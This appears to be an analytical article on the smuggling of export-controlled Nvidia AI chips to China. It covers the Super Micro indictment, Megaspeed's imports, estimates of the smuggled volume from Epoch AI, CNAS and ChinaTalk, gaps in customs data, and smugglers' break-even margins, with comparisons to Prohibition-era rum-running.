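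By the summer the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers. According to prosecutors, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, to stand in for those already in China. In August 2025 the team recorded 2,107 servers. EconoTimes, citing the indictment, reports that one of the auditors was elsewhere, staying with a buyer in the region. Some of the same replicas allegedly reappeared when Commerce Department officials came to inspect. On 18 December 2025, the day before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others changing serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm while answering questions.

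Both inspections relied on evidence controlled by the person being inspected. Counting boxes with the right stickers does not show what is inside them. Switching on a sample of the machines would probably have exposed the replicas, as would asking for the company's electricity bill, since it had supposedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers to use.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment that replaced an earlier one and added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who owns several Chinese companies, including one that makes components for missile and radar systems. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors for the first time named Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, and alleged that the defendants had diverted servers partly on its behalf. They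 said Megaspeed claims to offer legitimate cloud services "but also facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Shao allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments to China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he also allegedly used his own companies as fronts to hide who the orders were for.

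The new allegations also describe an attempt to get around a compliance check. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement and agency reports, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June. Prosecutors say that in July Liaw urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly. Liaw also allegedly pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns about suspicious purchases to finish their reviews faster.

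If this account is right, Super Micro's compliance staff correctly identified a bad customer, but the orders continued under another name. A hold on one company does little to stop a buyer who can order through another, especially when a senior executive of the seller knows about it. The staff might at least have recognised Shao, who had visited the California offices of an American manufacturer with Liaw in January 2025. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reproduces a photograph taken there, which appeared in the indictment.

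Sun, the only one of the four men to have admitted anything, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The most serious, conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so he may become the main witness against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Sun's plea proves nothing against the others. Super Micro has said it is cooperating with the investigation and that the alleged conduct broke its policies and evaded its controls.

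### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed was already under suspicion before the new indictment. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, five months after the first chip controls. From then until November 2025 it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 136,000 units, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online, a Thai news site. More than half were Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware calls Megaspeed Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

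The $4.6 billion measures imports into Malaysia and Indonesia, not diversion to China. Those imports needed no licence if Megaspeed was what it appeared to be. Megaspeed could also lawfully earn money from Chinese customers without shipping them chips. It rented computing power to Alibaba, and American rules allowed such rentals until the remote-access rule of November 2026, so a large Chinese customer base does not prove smuggling.

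According to Tom's Hardware, a Bloomberg investigation found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity could explain, which pointed towards diversion. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Cotton's office cited a report of near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and of a Malaysian data centre where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. The chips had come through a subsidiary of Inspur. The office put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of the chip supplier's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year.

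The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. A data-centre company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital later removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed has said that it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business". It is not a defendant in the Super Micro case.

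### Where the prosecutions stand

EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions at the start of December 2026. Some have pleaded guilty, and courts have entered judgments against some. In one case a judge excluded key evidence. In August, prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China.

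| Case | What prosecutors allege | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: Sun | Brokered sales and helped to stage replicas | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |
| Super Micro: Liaw | Directed orders through a pass-through company | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Super Micro: Chang and Shao | Took part in the same conspiracy | Charged; both at large |
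| Tampa | A property company fronted for Chinese buyers; 400 A100s shipped | Before the court; in May 2026 the government was seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Ordered 1,250 servers through Thai firms; neither order completed | Arrested or surrendered in March 2026 on criminal complaints |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers went to China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

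The criminal complaint against Zheng, Kelly and English comes before any grand jury indictment. Gerut reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. Prosecutors do not allege that any chips from the two orders reached China, so the case should be counted as an attempt, not as leakage.

### What C4ADS found in public records

In September 2026, C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, described three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users (C4ADS, 2026). It used public records (Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers), whereas prosecutors depend on informants, seized phones and subpoenas.

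C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) first examined universities and research institutions, which bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often small items in contracts for many products, and the sellers were often regional firms that were not authorised Nvidia dealers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded one such firm a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. Scripps News published a related investigation in November, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

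These purchases show who ended up with the chips, but not how or when the chips entered China. Nvidia could lawfully sell A800s to China until October 2023, and A100s until the first ban, so a university that bought either in 2025 might have received old stock that was imported legally. The H100s in Costello's military records are harder to explain this way, because the H100 went on sale only around the time the ban began.

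Using trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one server. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, had already found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060, some of which went through a Vietnamese company to a firm in Suzhou. In earlier work with The New York Times, C4ADS had traced another Vietnamese company that imported servers from Taiwan, apparently with restricted chips inside, and shipped similar hardware onwards.

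These traders did not hide much. C4ADS could count a shipment only if the records explicitly mentioned the chip, so in 50 cases someone had accurately described the goods to a customs authority. Customs officers in the three countries could have noticed, but enforcing the American ban was not their job.

C4ADS's third subject was ownership. Its example was Megaspeed, whose chain of owners, it said, "may have ties" to China. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026), published in Time magazine, also used corporate records to connect the company with past Chinese state investment. Under the 2023 licence rule, if Megaspeed's ultimate parent were Chinese, the company would have needed a licence for every advanced chip it bought, even one that never left Malaysia. But an opaque ownership chain can hide a breach of that rule even when no chips enter China, so it is weaker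 evidence of diversion than the trade data.

C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the court cases support this. The university purchases and the 50 shipments add up to $15.1 million, about 3% of what prosecutors say left for China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Public records mostly show small traders who fill in forms honestly. Epoch AI's count, based on indictments and press investigations, came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

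### Nvidia's checks on its customers

Nvidia says that its checks work and that diverted systems are a poor purchase. A spokesperson told Gerut in May 2026 that the company's due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, that it gives no service or support for diverted systems, and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". The Thai orders support part of this, if Nvidia was the chip designer that could not find the customer. The loss of support probably makes large diverted systems harder to run, but it did not deter the Chinese buyers in the Super Micro case, if the prosecutors are right about how much they ordered.

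Confidence in Nvidia's checks fell sharply in the autumn. On 2 October, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence. In November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after revelations about his relationship with a businesswoman who had led Megaspeed until 2025. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. At the end of November Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board.

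Huang told lawmakers at the start of December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Within a week, prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed had diverted them. Both statements can be honest, since prosecutors can read text messages that a supplier never sees. But Nvidia had been concerned enough about Megaspeed to stop selling to it eighteen months earlier, and still had not established what became of the chips. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. The indictment does not accuse the businesswoman, although it refers to an unnamed owner who appears to match her description. *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims* (Combs, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement.

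Critics blame the way Nvidia sells. Caro (2026) argued in Fortune's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that the company grew rich without knowing where its chips went. That is plausible, because Nvidia sells through server makers and distributors, but the government's performance is also in dispute. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and his deputies had impeded smuggling investigations, and that department investigators had turned to the FBI instead.

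Some of the chips that worry Congress were sold lawfully, so they do not count as leakage. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the Commerce Department had approved Nvidia's sale of at least 879,000 advanced chips to firms with ties to China's armed forces, according to *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026).

### The chip route and the Windsor route

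Rum-running and chip smuggling both rely on a first sale that looks lawful and a false destination. A brewery in Ontario sold beer to an exporter, and a motorboat carrying it cleared customs for Cuba. A manufacturer in California sells servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which certifies that it will keep them.

At Windsor, declaring a false destination mostly saved export duty. Canadian law allowed the sale even if the distiller, the dock owner and the customs officer all knew that the whisky was going to Michigan. An American server maker, by contrast, commits a crime if it sells goods that it knows are going to China without a licence, so a chip smuggler has to deceive the seller or find help inside the company. This may be why rum-runners bribed the border patrol, whereas the accused insiders in the Super Micro case were an executive and a manager of the company that made the servers.

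The chip trade also needs far more capital. Three workers from Ecorse entered the liquor business with their savings, 25 cases and a rowing boat, whereas English's deposit alone was $20 million. An order of that size requires a bank transfer, a purchase order, a signed certificate, a warehouse lease and freight bookings, and each creates a record at a firm outside the scheme. Whisky shipments left a stamped B-13 in Windsor but very few records on the Michigan side, so a patrol had to catch a crew during the few minutes of the crossing or at the landing. Investigators can reconstruct a chip deal years later, and in these cases they had group chats and warehouse camera footage.

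So far the records have been more useful for punishing diversion than for stopping it. The spring 2025 shipments had left months before the August audit, and prosecutors brought charges the following March. The Thai orders are the exception, because two companies examined the paperwork before delivering anything.

A good record also gives police no power across a border. Rum-runners were safe once they were back across the middle of the river. Of the three men in the new indictment, Shao is believed to be in China and Chang lives in Taiwan, so an American court can currently try only Liaw.

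## How many chips leak, and through which countries

Court cases and customs forms cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated the size of the whole trade in two ways and combined the results. It divided the known cases by a guess at the share of smuggling that comes to light, and it multiplied the number of dealers in China who sell banned chips by the sales per dealer. It concluded that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. It gave a 90% chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

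That total leaves out computing that Chinese firms rented abroad. It's also a product of several guesses, some of which affect it far more than others.

### Scaling up from the known cases

Epoch AI listed alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, using indictments, a plea deal and press investigations, and excluded known failed attempts. The twelve entries total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000) account for 89% of that computing power. The smallest entry involves a college student and six A100s.

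Megaspeed imported 136,000 processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, or some may have been somewhere Nvidia didn't look.

To get from the list to a total, Epoch AI needed to know how much of what people allege is true and how much of the smuggling anyone has detected. In simplified form:

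smuggled total = alleged chips × accuracy of the allegations ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's central values are 80% for accuracy and 25% for detection. Applied to all 282,000 H100-equivalents, they give a total of about 900,000, well above Epoch AI's reported median of 530,000 for this side of its model. The difference probably comes mostly from the two big entries, which Epoch AI discounts before applying these rates. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Using the midpoints of these ranges reduces the list to about 190,000 and the total to about 610,000.

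| Detection rate | Total if every alleged chip counts | Total with the two big entries at their midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI ran its own Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates the total, building up a spread of answers. Its 90% interval for this side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same as the range in the right-hand column, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Smuggling would be eight times as large at a 10% detection rate as at 80%, and Epoch AI says the evidence does not let it choose between them with confidence. Its main text gives the range as 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

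The central guess of 25% draws on research that puts the detection rate at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI thinks these are better models for chip smuggling than drug smuggling is, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace the earlier deals. That seems right for a trade that leaves invoices and freight bookings. But detection rates for fraud depend on estimates of how much fraud goes undetected, and there is no particular reason to expect chip brokers to get caught as often as tax evaders.

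The rate also changes whenever a big case comes to light. If Epoch AI had made its estimate in February 2026, a month before prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, the midpoint list would have come to about 84,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25%, the estimated total would have been about 270,000, less than half the later figure, even though the amount of smuggling was the same. Another case of that size would raise the estimate again, unless Epoch AI also raised its detection rate.

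### Do the two biggest entries overlap?

Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, as separate firms. It noted press reports that Megaspeed bought from Aivres and directly from Nvidia. If the December 2026 indictment is right that the Super Micro defendants were working partly for Megaspeed, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

The Super Micro and Megaspeed entries probably have few chips in common, because they measure different things. The first covers servers that Company-1 bought, and the second covers chips that Megaspeed imported in its own name and that Nvidia could not later find. A server that Company-1 ordered on Megaspeed's behalf and sent straight to China would appear only in the Super Micro entry. To appear in both, it would also have had to enter Malaysia or Indonesia as a Megaspeed import, which would have defeated the purpose of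 hiding Megaspeed's name.

The public allegations don't rule out overlap between the missing Megaspeed chips and the Company-1 chips. If every missing Megaspeed chip was also a Company-1 chip, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. Using the midpoints, the estimate from this side of the model would drop by about 30%.

Other parts of the indictment point to a higher total. Prosecutors now say that Megaspeed helped to divert chips, so Epoch AI's lowest assumption, that none of the missing chips went to China, looks less plausible than it did in April. Epoch AI's list also omits the order for more than 1,000 servers that Liaw allegedly tried to place through a Japanese company. If that order went through, and each server held eight B200s, it would add about 8,000 chips, or roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents.

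### Counting the sellers in China

The other side of the model starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips in China. They are easier to find than the smugglers, because they need customers and their business is legal there. Epoch AI relied on reporters who had searched for them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

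Epoch AI took this method, and most of its ranges, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without a dealer, so Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle 82% of the trade. Dividing 120,000 by that share gives about 146,000 chips.

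For 2025 the range of dealers is wider, 20 to 200, because reporters wrote less about their number that year. Epoch AI also allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the United States had banned the H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in those months, including almost $400 million by one firm, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, but its estimate for the whole of 2025 averages 120,000 a quarter. If that estimate is right, the reporters missed the equivalent of nearly two-thirds of an average quarter's trade, in what was probably a busy quarter. They may well have missed that much, since $1 billion was a minimum.

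The weak point here is the volume per dealer, which ranges almost sixtyfold. A few very large sellers can make up most of the total, and nobody knows how many there are. Dealers may also buy from one another, which would count the same chip twice.

The resale side of the model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It roughly agrees with the diversion side, as it should, since every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then find a user in China. Epoch AI combined the two by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both sides have a long tail of very high values, and one high draw raises an average more than one low draw lowers it.

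Averaging also narrows the interval, which is hard to justify in full. The narrowing would be reasonable if the errors on the two sides were independent, but the press supplied much of the evidence for both, and Epoch AI concedes that some chips in the Financial Times report may be the same ones that prosecutors traced from Super Micro. This overlap does not inflate the total, because the model averages the two sides instead of adding them, but it does make their agreement weaker confirmation. An analyst who was unsure which method was right would keep a range closer to the full spread, from about 200,000 to 2 million.

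### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in the CNAS paper that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk from server makers or chip makers, and send part of the purchase to China. People later suspected Megaspeed of using something like the second route.

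As a check that does not depend on its model, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per single-card listing, which implied about 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have good reason to exaggerate their stock. However, one start-up founder in China had separately guessed that the country held more than 100,000 H100s that year.

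*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, combines the CNAS figure for 2024 with a similar simulation for 2025. The median estimate was 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 and 452,000 for the two years together. Before the Super Micro indictment, the same simulation had given 240,000 for 2025, so this one piece of news raised the estimate by 30%.

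| Smuggled into China, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS counted chips, and the 103,000 in the table is Epoch AI's conversion of that count to H100-equivalents. About a third of the chips in the CNAS estimate were older A100s, which have roughly a third of an H100's computing power. ChinaTalk assumed that almost all were H100s or better and counted each chip as one H100-equivalent. Most of the remaining difference comes from 2025. Epoch AI thinks that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed.

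The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, Epoch AI borrowed the dealer method from CNAS, and all three used many of the same newspaper reports. If reporters in 2024 misjudged the number of dealers, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's figures also show that the computing power smuggled tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips rose by only two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. Computing power grew faster because the chips had become more powerful. Rum-runners, by contrast, had to land twice as many cases of whisky to double the supply, because a case held as much in 1929 as in 1920.

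The share of chips that leaked depends on the total they are measured against, as it did with liquor. Epoch AI's third is a share of the AI computing power physically in China, with the rest coming from legal imports and Chinese-made chips. The share would be about a fifth at the low end of its interval and more than half at the high end. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is about a quarter of its own figure for chips inside China, and 16% once it adds the computing that Chinese firms use abroad. CNAS counted only what China acquired in 2024, and estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the capacity suited to training models (with a range up to 40%) and 6% of the capacity suited to running them (up to 30%). Epoch AI's 660,000 is about 3% of all AI computing power worldwide, comparable to what the American AI company xAI had at the time.

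All these medians except the lowest CNAS figure exceed 8%, the share of illicit American spirits that Canada's declared exports could have supplied in 1930. The comparison is loose because the spirits figure is a share of one year's drinking, while the chip figures are mostly shares of machines accumulated over several years. Even so, smuggling probably matters more to China's AI developers than it did to American drinkers.

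### Two customs records of the same trade

Trade statistics give a rough check on smuggling that doesn't require guessing how much of it is caught. A server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's records and as an import in China's. If China's total is much larger, some goods left Malaysia without an accurate declaration, or the two customs services counted differently. In 1931, the Wickersham Commission used a cruder version of this check on Canada's declared whisky exports to the West Indies.

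China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis of September 2026. The gap fits smuggling, because an exporter in Malaysia has reason to hide a banned shipment and the importer in China has much less. Malaysia began to require permits for exports of advanced American chips on 14 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025), and from then on declaring a shipment truthfully could get it stopped. Exporters previously had mainly American investigators to worry about, so their motive to lie was weaker for most of the period.

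At least one shipment had the kind of declaration that would open such a gap. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.1 million, in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur airport. The papers described them as "electronic components", according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). A customs office that believed the papers would have recorded the servers in the wrong category. Officials have said only that the servers were going to another Asian country, so the case does not show a route to China.

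Lawful trade can produce a gap too:

- Importing countries usually record where a good was made, while exporting countries record where it is going next. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong who sells it on to Shanghai, China can record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Hong Kong.
- Goods that only pass through a port or free-trade zone may never enter the export figures.
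- Import values normally include freight and insurance, and export values do not. For servers this is unlikely to exceed a few per cent.
- Customs records classify servers by type, not by whether American law bans the chips inside. China could lawfully buy ordinary servers from Malaysia, and H20 servers until April 2025.

Freight costs cannot explain a difference of more than six to one. Sales through Hong Kong could explain much of it, but they are hard to separate from smuggling because smugglers use Hong Kong too. The two totals support no stronger claim than Epoch AI's, that the data are "consistent with" smuggling. Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong would help settle the matter.

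If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price implied by Epoch AI's Super Micro entry. That is 27% of the median estimate of all smuggling through 2025, or between 11% and 62% across the estimate's interval. The true figure for Malaysia could be higher, since some smugglers must misdescribe goods at both export and import. CNAS mentions shipments labelled as tea or toys.

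### Is there a Detroit for chips?

Nobody has published a figure for the share of smuggled chips that passes through any one country, like the claim that three-quarters of smuggled liquor crossed the Detroit River. The available evidence measures different things in different places, so most of it cannot be added together.

| Country | Evidence | Size | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
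| Malaysia | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian records, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | Servers of all kinds; lawful trade may explain part |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Imports by Megaspeed, a Singapore company | $4.6 billion | Imports, most of which Nvidia later found in place |
| Singapore | Three people arrested over AI servers in 2025 | $390 million | Suspected diversion |
| Southeast Asian country that prosecutors have not named | Purchases by Company-1 | $2.5 billion | All purchases; prosecutors say most went to China |
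| Vietnam, India and Malaysia | Shipments that C4ADS found in trade data | $13.4 million | Only goods whose papers named the chip |
| Thailand | Two orders in the Zheng case | 1,250 servers | Failed attempts |

Malaysia is the strongest candidate for Detroit's role. But to match the 75% share attributed to Detroit, it would have had to pass on about 495,000 of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate, nearly three times what the trade gap could account for. That would be possible only if most Malaysian traffic was missing from Chinese records too, or if it went through Hong Kong and China recorded it as coming from somewhere else.

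Malaysia also doesn't look like the kind of transit depot that St Pierre was. It imported $4.9 billion of GPUs in 2024 and another $6.5 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which takes Taiwanese government data from a social media post. Even if the whole trade gap was smuggling, it would equal only 28% of those sixteen months' imports, and a smaller share of two full years' imports. Most of the chips either stayed in Malaysia or went elsewhere. Malaysia, unlike St Pierre with its whisky, can use the chips itself, in its data centres.

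Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to about $1.9 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce, citing the same Taiwanese agency, puts the March 2025 figure at $2.4 billion. Tom's Hardware also noted that the AI Diffusion Rule was about to take effect, so some of the surge may have been companies stocking up for lawful use.

Singapore's share is even harder to state. In the cases, it is mainly where a company has its registered address, and the hardware may never go there. Megaspeed's hardware went to Malaysia and Indonesia. A count based on the buyer's address would assign Singapore a large part of the traffic that a count based on physical shipments would assign to Malaysia. This problem hardly arose at Detroit, because the dock and the exporter were usually on the same stretch of river.

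Chip sellers can't identify all the routes. In Senate testimony in early December, Jensen Huang said that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. The government has done no more than name five countries of concern in its November rule. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Chinese companies that offer banned Nvidia chips to buyers in Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of these companies says it gets the chips from Malaysia, so chips that go from Malaysia to Hong Kong may end up in Russia rather than China.

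Chip smuggling is probably less concentrated in one place than rum-running was at Detroit. Whisky was bulky for its price, so smugglers gained a lot from a crossing of a few minutes next to a big city. A server that sells for more than $200,000 can be flown from almost anywhere for a small fraction of its price. A chip smuggler mainly needs a place where a large order from an unfamiliar company looks normal, as it does in several countries with new data centres.

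Large orders can still concentrate the traffic in one country for a time. Half of the computing power on Epoch AI's list comes from the Super Micro case, and most of that went through one buyer, Company-1. If prosecutors name Company-1's country, that country's known share will rise sharply.

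## How many losses a smuggler can absorb

Police can seize a large share of a smuggler's shipments without ruining the business, because the shipments that get through pay for the ones that don't. Suppose a smuggler pays c for each unit, including the cost of moving it, and can sell it in the banned market for P. If the authorities seize a share L of the units, each unit sent earns (1 − L) × P on average. Smuggling pays while that is more than c, which means while L is below the break-even loss rate:

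break-even loss rate = 1 − c/P

A good that doubles in price on the way has a break-even loss rate of 50%. If the price rises by only a quarter, the rate is 20%. The rate depends only on the ratio of cost to price, so the same formula applies to a case of whisky and a half-million-dollar server.

### One boatload in five

In 1931 the Wickersham Commission reported that smuggling organisations using "mother boats", ships that waited off the coast while small craft ferried the liquor ashore, could operate profitably if they landed one boatload in five. This implies that they could lose at least 80% of their boatloads and still break even, and that a boatload sold for at least five times its cost. The commission thought the margin more than covered anything ordinary enforcement could do. When agents broke up one of these organisations, its experienced members soon formed another.

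The commission did not explain how it reached the figure, and the remark does not apply directly to the Detroit River. A runner there had no ships or radio stations to pay for, but he probably also earned less per case, since anyone with a boat could compete with him.

Actual losses were probably well below 80%. At the busy ports, customs officers usually held a tenth of all cases for examination, chosen at random. A smuggler who hid ten cases of whisky in a lawful cargo would lose one on average. If finding one case led the officers to open the rest, he had a 65% chance of losing everything, since the chance that customs picked none of the ten was 0.9^10, or 35%. He could still make money at that rate with a fivefold markup. Some smugglers did better, because dock workers swapped the cases that customs had picked.

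Moonshiners made similar calculations. According to the Wickersham Commission, a large illicit still quickly paid for itself, and its owners counted seizures as overheads. They hired lawyers for arrested workers, paid their fines, supported their families if they went to prison and gave them their jobs back afterwards.

### The markup on a banned chip

Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes both a cost and a resale price for two deals. In one, a dealer sold about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million for $103 million, a break-even loss rate of 51%. In the other, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a rate of 22%.

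The two dealers charged similar prices, $51,500 and $47,900 a chip, but the chips cost $25,000 each in the first deal and $37,500 in the second. The $50 million is only approximate, and Epoch AI's cost column is meant to show the manufacturer's price, which may be less than a smuggler paid. If the first dealer had paid $37,500 a chip, his break-even rate would have been 27%. Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which puts the break-even rate between 33% and 50%. On these figures, chip smugglers in 2024 and 2025 had much thinner margins than the liquor organisations.

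Their margins have since widened. Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* reports the premium in mid-2025, when Gate of the Era was selling racks of B200s. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, gives US and Chinese prices for the newer eight-chip B300 server. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* relays Financial Times figures collected by June. The latest prices come from a Washington Post reporter's visit to Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market in November. Shalev (2026) gives the range in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, a newsletter article, and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, calls it a markup of five to six times.

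| When | Product | Price in China | Price in the US | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–July 2025 | B200 racks | 50% above the US price | – | 33% |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 12% |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 45% |
| By June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.14 million) | $550,000 (April price) | 52% |
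| September 2026 | B300 server | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 70–75% |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3 million–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 80–85% |

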